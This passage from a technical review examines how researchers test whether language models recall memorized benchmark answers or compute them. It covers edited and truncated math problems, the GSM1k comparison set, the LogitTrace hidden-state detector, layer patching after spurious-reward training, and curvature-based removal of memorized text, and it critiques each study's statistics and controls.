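Some edits do not change the answer. For example, a baker who packs rolls into boxes of six fills four boxes whether she has 24 rolls or 25. To estimate the share of such edits, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve each original problem and its edited copy once. In English, its two answers were the same for 10% of the problems in the 32B model's set and for 7% in each of the other two.

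On those problems, the old answer is correct and should not count as a sign of memory. Let *m* be the reported matching ratio, *u* the share of edits that leave the answer unchanged, and *c* the share of those problems that the model solves. The ratio among the problems whose answer really changed is then

r = (m − u × c) / (1 − u)

For the 32B model's direct answers, *m* is 0.32 and *u* is 0.10. Its accuracy on paraphrases suggests a value of about 0.80 for *c*, which gives

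r = (0.32 − 0.08) / 0.90 = 0.27

With a chain of thought, the model solves almost every problem, and the ratio falls from 0.20 to about 0.11. The correction may be slightly too large, because Gemini could have recalled some of the old answers. In that case, fewer than 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged.

The ten attempts are a bigger problem. The paper gives no separate rule for counting a match. Its results table is headed pass@10, and its appendix says that the team evaluated each of the ten samples separately, so an item most likely counts as a match if any one of the ten answers equals the old answer. If a model hits the old answer by accident with probability *q* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

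1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If *q* is only 3%, this comes to 26%. Accidental hits at that rate could produce almost all of the corrected ratio of 0.27.

A rate of 3% is plausible because the edits are small. When 24 becomes 25, the correct answer moves from 27 to 28, and an error of one gives the old answer. Small answers are also easy to hit by chance, and 38 of the 250 MGSM problems have a single-digit answer. Unlike the GSM-Symbolic templates, the editing rule does not check that divisions still come out even. Sharing 25 rolls equally among six people gives 4.17 each, and a model biased toward whole numbers may round to the old answer, 4.

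It would help to use a stricter matching test that counts the old answer only when it is the most common of the ten. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) had Minerva, a Google model trained on scientific and mathematical text, write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of the 62-billion-parameter version on GSM8K from 52.4% to 68.5%. In their explanation, wrong answers are spread out because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right. By the same reasoning, the stricter test would remove most accidental hits but keep an answer that the model had firmly memorized.

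The accidental rate can also be measured. A *fresh item* is a comparable problem that the model cannot have memorized, because someone published it after the model was trained or a program generated it at random. Researchers could apply the same edits to fresh items and count how often the model gives the answer to the unedited version. It has never seen that answer, so every match is an accident. If *b* is this baseline, the share of published items with a recalled answer would be roughly

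s = (r − b) / (1 − b)

With *r* at 0.27, *s* would be 0.23 if the baseline were 0.05, but only 0.09 if it were 0.20. Liu and colleagues did not include fresh items, so their results fit either baseline.

The other languages also suggest that many of the matches are not recall. The 7B model's matching ratio for direct answers was 0.52 in Swahili, compared with 0.31 in English. GSM8K is an English benchmark, so a model has probably seen its problems far more often in English than in Swahili translation. One likely reason for the higher Swahili ratio is that the model solves few Swahili problems, so lucky hits make up more of the selected set. A model that barely understands the question may also fall back on a remembered answer, which would be recall. The 32B model's ratio in Japanese was 0.47, but the edits worked less well in that language, and Gemini also gave the same answer to both versions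 in 15% of cases.

Liu and colleagues describe their ratios as an upper bound on memorization, because some edits left the answer unchanged. But the ratios can bound only the kind of recall that survives the edit. If a model retrieves an answer only when the wording and numbers match exactly, changing a number stops the retrieval. The model then gives some other answer, and the test counts this as evidence against memorization even though the model recalled its answer to the original problem.

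Another experiment in the same study fits the researchers' interpretation better. They cut the models' written reasoning at different points and asked for the answer each time. For the 32B model in English, accuracy averaged over all these points was 0.75 on MGSM but 0.18 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. When they gave less weight to correct answers at points where the visible reasoning already tended to contain the answer, the figures were 0.53 and 0.06. A model that works out answers internally should do worse on harder problems, whereas a problem's difficulty does not make a stored three-digit answer harder to retrieve. However, recall could also explain part of the gap, because half of the AIME problems come from the 2025 contest, which took place after DeepSeek had released these models, and grade-school problems may have more copies on the web.

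### Half a question

Wu and colleagues tested for memorization by giving models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question and letting them continue. They checked whether the continuation reproduced the missing text word for word and whether it contained the correct final answer. The models could write out full solutions, so these are chain-of-thought results. In the main runs, the models received the text without chat formatting and generated the most probable token at each step.

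The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60% of each question. AMC has 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The MIT set has the 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems that Lewkowycz and colleagues collected from the university's public course materials. The LiveMathBench version has 100 problems and dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5.

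| Model and benchmark | Full question: correct (%) | 60% shown: rest restored exactly (%) | 60% shown: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 53.0 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MIT problems | 14.7 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 7.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
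| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The restored text is very strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 questions exactly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 19 of the same questions, so their endings are not easy to predict in general. If Qwen were simply better at finishing mathematics questions, it should also have completed some of the new ones, but it completed none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. Zero out of 100 implies a true rate of probably no more than 3%.

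The answers are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B's 2.4% is a poor comparison for Qwen's 53.6%, because in this setup Llama solved only 1.6% of the full questions and so had almost no accuracy to lose. A fairer comparison is the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, which solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones. It kept about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. The contrast with LiveMathBench has the same weakness, because Qwen went from seven correct answers to two, which is too few to show much about the effect of the missing text.

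Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems correctly when given the full question, and also when given only 80%, 60% or 40% of it. Competition problems rarely contain that much unnecessary text, so by far the simplest explanation is that the model had stored those problems, their solutions or both.

How much a correct completion proves depends on where the question is cut. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Llama-3.1-8B completed three exactly, even though Meta had released the model the year before the contest. Given 60%, it completed none. AIME questions often end in a stock phrase that asks for the sum of two numbers, and a model can predict that phrase without having seen the problem. An exact completion of a single question is therefore convincing only if the missing part contains details that nobody could guess, such as particular numbers.

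Wu and colleagues also cut the problems by length, not content, so the first 60% may include all of a problem's numbers or none of them. Some of the 15.0% of problems that the instruction-trained Llama got right may have kept all their numbers. Others may have been right by chance, since any continuation that contained the right answer counted as correct.

Failing the test is weak evidence that a model has *not* stored an item. Adding chat formatting lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on questions cut to 60% of their length from 53.6% to 20.2%, although the model and its training data were the same. Its accuracy on full questions also fell, but less, from 72.2% to 50.6%.

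Later training can have a similar effect. Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model not trained to act as an assistant, restored 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of their text. Qwen3-14B, which was trained as an assistant, restored only 7.4%, although both models solved 74.0% of the full questions. The additional training may have erased some of the stored text or only made the model less likely to continue a user's question.

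Publishing a problem also does not guarantee that a model will memorize it. The source material for the MIT problems has been public for years, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored only one of the 272 questions. This may be because contractors had rewritten each problem to stand alone, so the wording no longer matched the course pages.

### Problems that a model cannot have stored

Both tests need fresh items for comparison. Wu and colleagues produced some with a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with *n* steps, it takes two shorter expressions with *n* − 1 steps between them and joins them with a randomly chosen plus, minus, multiplication or division sign. One of the five-step problems is

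45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.000365. The two outer squares add up to 8586, and the middle part adds about 0.000365. The team generated 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps.

Longer problems are more likely to be new to a model. Two whole numbers and one operation allow only about 40,000 problems, and many of those must already be on the web. Six whole numbers and five operations allow more than 10¹⁵, even before counting fractions and powers, so a model is extremely unlikely to have seen any particular one.

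On these problems, the Qwen2.5 models behaved as we would expect if they were computing the answers. With chat formatting, and with written steps, accuracy fell steadily as the number of operations grew. Without chat formatting, it peaked at three steps and then declined.

This shows that the models can do multi-step arithmetic on problems they haven't seen, but it is a poor baseline for MATH-500. The expressions contain no story or geometry and don't require choosing which operation to use. Many also have long decimal answers that are hard to reproduce exactly. Wu and colleagues built the generator mainly to test whether training with spurious rewards still appears to help on problems that a model has not memorized.

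An earlier study by Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, matched a public benchmark much more closely. Its test set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. The team started with 2,108 problems, had a second group solve each one without seeing the intended answer, and discarded those on which the two answers disagreed. It then removed more problems so that the answers were about as large as in GSM8K, which deals with one of the difficulties that affected GSM-Symbolic.

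The two sets were hard to tell apart. Given four GSM8K problems and one from the new set, GSM1k, people picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The team tested models from 2024 and earlier, gave each model five worked examples, and had it write out its steps. Scores were up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so it cannot have relied on stored answers alone.

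Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link between this gap and memory of the text. For each model, they calculated how probable it found the GSM8K test problems:

L = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding ones, and *c* is the number of characters. A high *L* means the text is unsurprising to the model, perhaps because it was in the training data. Each extra percentage point of gap was associated with an increase of about 0.012 in *L*, which makes the full text of a 200-character problem about 11 times more probable.

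The relationship was loose, with a rank correlation across models of 0.36 (p = 0.03), where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in exactly the same order. The abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, but the detailed analysis gives it as the correlation itself. In either case, it compares whole models and does not show which items a model has memorized. L also has no baseline from the new problems, so a model that is good at predicting grade-school mathematics in general will have a high L even if it has never seen GSM8K.

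A set of newly written problems can serve as a baseline only for models whose training ended before the set became public. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but committed to publishing it by June 2025.

### Why a stored item is not always a recalled answer

A model can store the text of a question without being able to recall its answer. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 17 of the 30 exactly but answered only four correctly. It therefore reproduced at least 13 questions without giving the published answer. A few of the exact completions may have been predictable endings, but the model completed only five AIME 2025 questions when given the same share of the text, so predictable endings are unlikely to account for most of them.

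The GSM1k study found a similar separation for whole models. The Llemma models, which specialize in mathematics, assigned high probability to the GSM8K problems but did almost as well on the new ones. Their developers published the training data and had found a very small number of GSM8K examples in it. Conversely, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL assigned the GSM8K problems relatively low probability but had one of the largest gaps between its scores on the old and new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training gave it information about correct GSM8K solutions even if the problems themselves never appeared in the data.

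A model that has stored both a question and its answer may still compute the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the strongest models' small gaps, that these models may have seen GSM8K in training and still be able to solve new problems equally well. Evidence of storage shows that a model could have recalled an answer, but not whether it recalled or computed the answer in a given case.

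A written solution does not prove that the model computed its answer. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen often followed a restored question with coherent reasoning, and sometimes with valid Python code that had not been run, but such a solution could also be a copy. Lewkowycz and colleagues give an example where Minerva solved a MATH problem by a different method from the published solution. Minerva is therefore unlikely to have copied the published solution, but other people's solutions may also be online.

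Faulty steps before a correct answer are not a clear sign of recall, because they are common even on recent problems. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) graded each step as well as the final answer on *GeoLaux*, a set of 2,186 geometry problems from two recent years of Chinese high-school entrance exams. GPT-4.1 answered 57.8% of the problems correctly but solved only 13.4% without any error in its steps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91.2% and 77.8%.

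Fu and colleagues attribute much of this to the format of the questions. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and a proof problem states its conclusion, which models often supported with flawed reasoning. A correct answer after faulty steps could therefore come from memory, but it could also be a guess from the list of options or be taken from the question. Anyone who treats such an answer as recall has to rule out these other sources first.

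Combining the two tests would separate storage from recall more directly. Researchers could change a number in the visible part of a question and cut off the rest. Suppose a model has stored the baker item and is given only "A baker makes 26 rolls, then 18 more, and". If it continues with "sells 15" and answers 29, it has recalled the missing number but computed the answer. If it continues with "sells 15" but answers 27, the old answer has probably come from memory along with the old text. To test direct answers, researchers would have to ask for the number immediately, before the model can write out the missing part of the question.

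## Signs inside the model that an answer was stored

Changing or shortening a question tests recall only indirectly, because the model no longer answers the published problem. Researchers who can read a model's hidden states can leave the problem unchanged and study how the model produces its answer. If the model retrieves 27 for the baker problem, the answer may appear in earlier layers than if it has to add and subtract first.

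### How LogitTrace classifies an item

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, built a detector on this idea. It gives the model the word "Problem:", the question and the word "Answer:", and reads the hidden states at the position where the answer would begin. The model has no room for written steps, so the detector examines direct answers. It processes each item in five steps:

1. It applies the logit lens after every layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token.
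2. It keeps only the tokens for the digits 0 to 9 and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It calculates two summaries of these ten probabilities p(d): the highest one, and the entropy H = −Σ p(d) ln p(d), which is high when the probability is spread over many digits.
4. It subtracts the previous layer's value from each of these twelve numbers, which gives twelve more.
5. A small convolutional network reads all 24 series from the first layer to the last and labels the item contaminated or clean. Its filters look for short patterns across three neighbouring layers.

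If all ten digits are equally likely, the highest probability is 0.10 and the entropy is 2.30. If a later layer gives 0.91 to the digit "2" and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.50. He and colleagues call this narrowing *commitment* and report that it tends to come earlier for contaminated items.

The rescaling in step 2 can exaggerate commitment. Suppose an early layer assigns the digits a total probability of 0.001, of which 0.0009 is on "2". The detector records 0.9 for "2", even though the layer assigns a probability of 0.999 to tokens that are not digits.

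The detector also does not use the correct answer, and the same pattern can appear whether the model is about to give a right or wrong number. At best, the detector can show that a model is familiar with a problem. Researchers would have to check separately whether the model retrieves its answer.

### Results on original and reworded items

He and colleagues took their contaminated items from MATH-500 and the AIME contests of 1983 to 2024. They gave a model part of each problem and kept the item if the model restored the missing text exactly. The clean items came from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math, the set of MIT course problems that Lewkowycz and colleagues collected. For each of four models, they trained a classifier on 80% of the items and held back the other 20%.

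They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite the items in three ways, which they call rephrased, perturbed and translated. The "perturbed" items keep the same correct answer. The instructions for perturbing were almost identical to those for rephrasing. They allowed synonyms and changes to word order and sentence structure, but required every number and formula to stay the same. A perturbed copy of the baker item would still start with 24 rolls and end with 27, so these items are not number-perturbed variants. They test whether the detector still works when the wording changes, but not how it responds when the stored answer becomes wrong.

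The table shows the percentage of items that the detector flagged as contaminated.

| Model | Original: contaminated | Original: clean | "Perturbed": contaminated | "Perturbed": clean | French: contaminated | French: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 5.6 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 20.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4 | 5.6 | 51.7 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 12.8 | 61.0 | 4.5 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
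| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 14.8 | 64.4 | 13.9 | 78.1 | 10.1 |

The detector works much better on reworded problems than a test that asks the model to complete the text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the completion test caught 15.8% of the contaminated items after the surface edits, while the detector caught 60.1%. The edits only slightly worsened the detector's ranking of the items. A random contaminated item had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one before the edits and a 95% chance after them. The edits seem to have lowered the scores of both groups, pushing many contaminated items below a fixed threshold.

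Some of the numbers in the table are uncertain because a second results table in the same paper gives different detection rates. It lists 90.0% instead of 64.4% for Qwen3-8B on perturbed items, and 92.9% instead of 95.7% for Llama-3.1-8B on the originals.

The results for reworded items may also be too favourable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates on the original items are consistent with a held-out test set in which the detector flagged 109 of 114 contaminated items and 3 of 54 clean ones. One false alarm among 54 clean items would be 1.9%, so the 1.5% false alarm rate on reworded items must come from a larger set. That rate is consistent with 4 false alarms among about 270 items, which would be the entire clean set if the 54 were a fifth of it. In that case, most of the reworded items were copies of problems the team had used to train the detector.

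### Stored problems or easier problems

The contaminated and clean items come from different benchmarks, so the classifier may have learned to tell the benchmarks apart. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, while answers to university science course problems are often decimals or formulas. A classifier that uses digit probabilities where the answer begins could pick up this difference without detecting memorization. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so at most about one in nine clean items can come from the same contest as the contaminated AIME problems.

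The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. In the chain-of-thought tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a far larger share of MATH-500 than of the MIT problems or LiveMathBench. Contamination may account for part of this gap, but many MATH-500 problems are also easier. A model will probably settle on the first digit of an answer earlier when it can easily compute the answer than when it can neither compute nor recall it.

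He and colleagues tried their Qwen2.5-Math-7B detector on the mathematics questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. It labelled 94.9% of them as familiar, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on these than on the rest. The team takes this as support for the detector, because other research has found contamination in MMLU. But nobody knows which of these questions the model has stored, and a detector that picked out easy questions rather than stored ones would produce the same gap.

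The labels are uncertain too. He and colleagues state that all three clean benchmarks appeared after the models, but the MIT set dates from 2022, before any of the four models existed. The completion test also flagged 8.7% of the clean items for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Wu and colleagues hid the last 40% of each question, the same model restored only one of the 402 problems in these three benchmarks. He and colleagues must have used much easier gaps, so some of the items they labeled contaminated may just have predictable endings.

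Two further experiments in the paper are meant to show where in the model the signal lies. In one, the team trained classifiers on only the first part of each model. They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and of precision, the share of flagged items that are really contaminated:

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 68.7 | 64.5 |
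| First half | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| All | 95.2 | 88.9 |

The F1 scores do not establish the team's conclusion that the signal emerges early, because F1 can be high without any signal if most items are contaminated. With 114 contaminated and 54 clean items, flagging everything gives a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 67.9% and an F1 of 80.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier using the first third of the layers scored lower than that F1, and the one using the first half scored about the same. Both may still have been better than chance, since F1 depends on the threshold. The evidence for an early signal is somewhat better for Llama-3.1-8B, where flagging everything would give an F1 of about 62%.

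In the other experiment, a simpler classifier used only the average of each series over all layers. It did no better than guessing, and He and colleagues conclude that the order of the layers carries essential information. However, they had already standardized every series within each item, which sets its average to zero. If they applied this step as described, the simpler classifier received only zeros and could only guess.

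The detector clearly separates two groups of problems, but the comparison does not show that memory is the reason. A comparison within one benchmark would be much more convincing. The truncated-question test by Wu and colleagues already divides MATH-500 into questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored and questions it did not, and the two groups are similar in size. If the detector gave higher scores to the restored questions than to equally difficult ones from the other group, the choice of benchmark could not explain the difference. In one experiment, He and colleagues avoided comparing benchmarks by fine-tuning a model on known problems, as discussed below with other training experiments.

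### Looking for the layers that retrieve an answer

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied recall in models prompted to reason step by step, so the results apply to chain of thought.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Earlier research found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were *spurious*, meaning that the program gave them at random, for the right format only, or for wrong answers. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so the improvement was puzzling. Yan and colleagues propose that the training makes the model retrieve answers it had already stored.

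They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. They called a test question *leaked* if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, and *stable* if it got it right both times. They treated the stable questions as cases of real reasoning. Their contaminated benchmarks were MATH-500 and Minerva Math, and their clean one was LiveMathBench. He et al. had used Minerva Math as a clean benchmark, so at least one of the two studies has mislabelled it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

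The first piece of evidence is the model's *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected it finds a text. For an answer of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ))

where P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer after the question and the preceding tokens. For an answer of a single token, the perplexity is 1/P, so it falls from 4 to 2 when the probability rises from 25% to 50%. During training with wrong answers as the reward target, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while that of the full text rose. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both rose. This fits a model that gets better at retrieving answers while its general command of language gets worse.

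To find the layers responsible, Yan and colleagues patched activations from the trained model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain came back. Patching MLPs restored more of the gain than patching attention. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20, out of 28, trigger the retrieval of stored answers, and that later layers adapt to the result.

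The patching results alone do not single out these three layers, because recovery was also high in the layers before them. The team also relies on other measurements. For example, the hidden states of leaked and stable questions moved apart fastest in layers 18 to 20, and a probe distinguished the two groups best at layer 20. But the model first got the leaked questions wrong and always got the stable ones right, so the probe may be detecting how difficult the questions are.

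Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed almost no recovery in any layer, but they are weak controls. Spurious training had barely improved them, so patching had hardly any gain to restore. Qwen3-8B is a more informative comparison because it improved a great deal and, according to Yan and colleagues, shows the same signs of contamination in truncated-question tests. Yet its patching results resembled those of Llama and OLMo. The team suggests that stored answers play a smaller role in Qwen3-8B, but the result still means that a contaminated model can lack the patching pattern.

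One example shows how hard it is to recognize a stored answer inside a chain of thought. A MATH-500 question asks for a + b when the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is a < x < b. The answer is −1 + 5 = 4. The model answered 4 in one run and 3 in another. Even in the wrong run, the logit lens showed MLPs in layers 23 to 25 favouring "4", which Yan and colleagues interpret as a trace of the memorized answer. But in that run the model had correctly written −2 < x − 1 < 4 and then failed to add 1 to the upper limit, so it took 4 as the value of b. The "4" in those layers may therefore have come from the model's own working.

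### Does "wrong before, right after" identify recall?

The label "leaked" depends on what the model got wrong before training, but one wrong attempt does not show that a model cannot solve a problem. For MATH-500, Yan and colleagues measured accuracy with a single attempt per question. In a later experiment, the original model solved 78% of the leaked questions. It could evidently solve most of them before training, and many probably got the label because of one unlucky attempt. On the leaked questions from Minerva Math, the original model scored 50%.

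The same rule also labels questions as leaked on LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues believe there was nothing to recall. They attribute the improvements there to better formatting and abilities the model already had, and note that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Better formatting could also have turned wrong answers into right ones on MATH-500, and the "leaked" label does not separate these cases from recall.

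The team did find other signs of memory in the leaked group. After training, the model restored more of the missing text in truncated MATH-500 questions and answered more of them correctly, but it did not clearly improve on LiveMathBench. The leaked group probably contains many problems the model has stored, though this alone does not show that the model recalled their answers.

The next experiment put the original MLP weights back into selected layers of the trained model. The table shows accuracy on the leaked questions.

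| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (%) | Minerva Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78 | 50 |
| Trained with spurious rewards | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed more of the gain than resetting layers 21 and 22, while accuracy on stable questions hardly changed. However, the first reset replaced three layers and the second replaced two. The percentages are all even, which suggests that each group had 50 questions. The two resets would then differ by three questions on each benchmark.

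The reverse experiment gives less support to the idea of a retrieval circuit. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and reset all the others, accuracy on the leaked Minerva questions was 46%, slightly below the original model's 50%. These layers contribute to the gain but did not reproduce any of it on their own.

### Turning MLP units up and down

Yan and colleagues also tried to control recall directly. An MLP consists of thousands of units, and its output is a weighted sum:

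MLP(x) = Σ kᵢ × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is a fixed vector for unit i, and kᵢ is how strongly the current input activates that unit. The team selected ten units per layer and multiplied their activations by a factor α. Setting α to 0.2 cuts a unit's contribution to a fifth, and setting it to 3 triples the contribution.

On the contaminated benchmarks, scaling the units had its largest effect at layer 18, where turning them down lowered accuracy by 3.8% and turning them up raised it by 4.4%. The clean benchmark showed no consistent pattern. The effects are small, and in a sweep across all layers, accuracy moved in steps of 2.5 points, which fits a sample of only 40 questions. In that sweep, scaling units in some of the earliest layers also brought accuracy up to 55%, while most other settings gave between 40% and 50%.

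Another difficulty is that Yan and colleagues ranked units by how active they were and by whether their vectors favoured tokens of the correct answer. Scaling up units that promote "27" will tend to make the answer 27 more likely, whether the model retrieved it or computed it. To show that the units are specific to memory, one would have to select units the same way on new problems of similar difficulty and find that scaling them has no effect.

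In one case, the written solution itself suggests recall. The question asks for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. With the units turned up, the model wrote a Python program and an output in which the running total passed 2 and was still rising at 2.519, but then stated that the sum approaches 2. That answer cannot have come from those numbers, so the model probably already knew it. It may not have learned the answer from the benchmark, since the same sum appears in many textbooks and problem collections.

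The team finally tested a selective version. A probe at layer 19 scores each question, and only if the score is high does the method halve the activations of 50 units. The results were as follows:

| Questions | Method applied | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked MATH-500 | 79 of 128 | 100.0 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
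| OlymMATH (easy, English) | 0 of 100 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

The probe clearly responds to something common in the MATH-500 group and almost absent from the newer benchmarks. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with OmniMATH, because the model solved 36% of the OmniMATH questions but the probe responded to only three. The probe could still be responding to the style of MATH questions.

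The method almost never intervened on the newer benchmarks, so the unchanged scores there do not show that it leaves computation intact. Of the 79 MATH-500 questions where it intervened, the model still solved 60. It lost 19 answers, which are the best candidates for recall. But the table includes no control in which the same units were turned down on problems the model must have computed, so some of the 19 may have failed because the intervention disrupted the model's reasoning or arithmetic.

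### A direction between two kinds of task

Other researchers have looked for a general difference between remembering and reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that call for reasoning and questions that call for factual knowledge. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions and subtracted one average from the other:

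r = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(memory questions)

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a question's position along r separated the two kinds well. Adding a multiple of r to the hidden states also improved results on reasoning benchmarks. For example, Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 49.0% to 53.1% when the model wrote out its steps.

The direction separates types of task, not stored items from new ones. Hong and colleagues put all of GSM8K on the reasoning side, so a GSM8K problem that a model has memorized still counts as reasoning. For another benchmark, they had GPT-4o score each question from 0 to 1, with instructions to add 0.5 if the question contained numbers or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation. They put questions that scored above 0.5 on the reasoning side. The direction may therefore partly reflect whether a question looks like mathematics.

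When Hong and colleagues pushed hidden states away from the reasoning side, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. A very small push even raised GSM8K accuracy slightly. The team suspects that the models remember some GSM8K problems and can answer them without reasoning. But Długosz and colleagues showed that the GSM-Symbolic variants also contain larger numbers, so any intervention that weakens arithmetic would probably reduce accuracy more on them. Testing new problems with numbers as small as those in GSM8K would help separate the two explanations.

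### Removing memorization also damages arithmetic

If stored text and the ability to calculate were in separate weights, researchers could remove the weights that hold the text and see which answers the model still gave. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this with OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

The method relies on the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. Changing the weights in some directions raises the loss quickly, and these directions have high *curvature*. A direction that the model uses for only one memorized passage has high curvature on that passage but very little on other text, so its average over many texts is low. Directions that the model uses for many kinds of text have a high average.

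The team split each MLP weight matrix into components and estimated the curvature of each from two quantities: the strength of a pattern in the matrix's inputs, μ, and the strength of a pattern in the error signals at its outputs, λ. The estimate is the product of the two:

curvature = λ × μ

They then kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up at least 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. If the components had curvatures of 40, 15, 10 and many small values adding up to 35, the method would keep only the first three. They edited layers 23 to 25 of 32 this way.

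Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data. Afterwards it recited 3.4% exactly. On famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less, but not equally:

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99 |
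| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall. The benchmarks behind the figure include both word problems with written steps and bare two-digit sums. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same steps and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep. Both then added 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model got 260 and the edited one got 220.

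Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations, and their experiment cannot distinguish between them. A model of this size may have memorized many arithmetic facts, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses on other text and that therefore have low average curvature. Memorization would fit the many small rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for bare sums, while calculation would fit the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed.

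The weights do not divide cleanly into one part for recall and another for computation. If a model no longer answered 27 to the baker problem after such an edit, it might have lost the stored answer or the ability to add 24 and 18. If it still answered 27, that would not prove it had computed the answer. On the factual questions, the edit hardly affected common types of fact, such as the largest city of a country, but reduced accuracy on the names of company heads by 78%, so a benchmark answer with many copies on the web might also survive.

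## Looking for intermediate values that are never written

A model can settle early on the first digit of an answer because it has stored the answer or because the problem is easy. Some researchers have therefore looked for a sign of computation instead, such as the baker problem's subtotal of 42 appearing in the hidden states before the model gives a direct answer. Checking whether 42 can be read there may not be enough to tell a computed answer from a recalled one.

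Both conclusions are much weaker than they look, because a probe can miss a value that is present and can output a value that the model never computed.

### What standard probes found before direct answers

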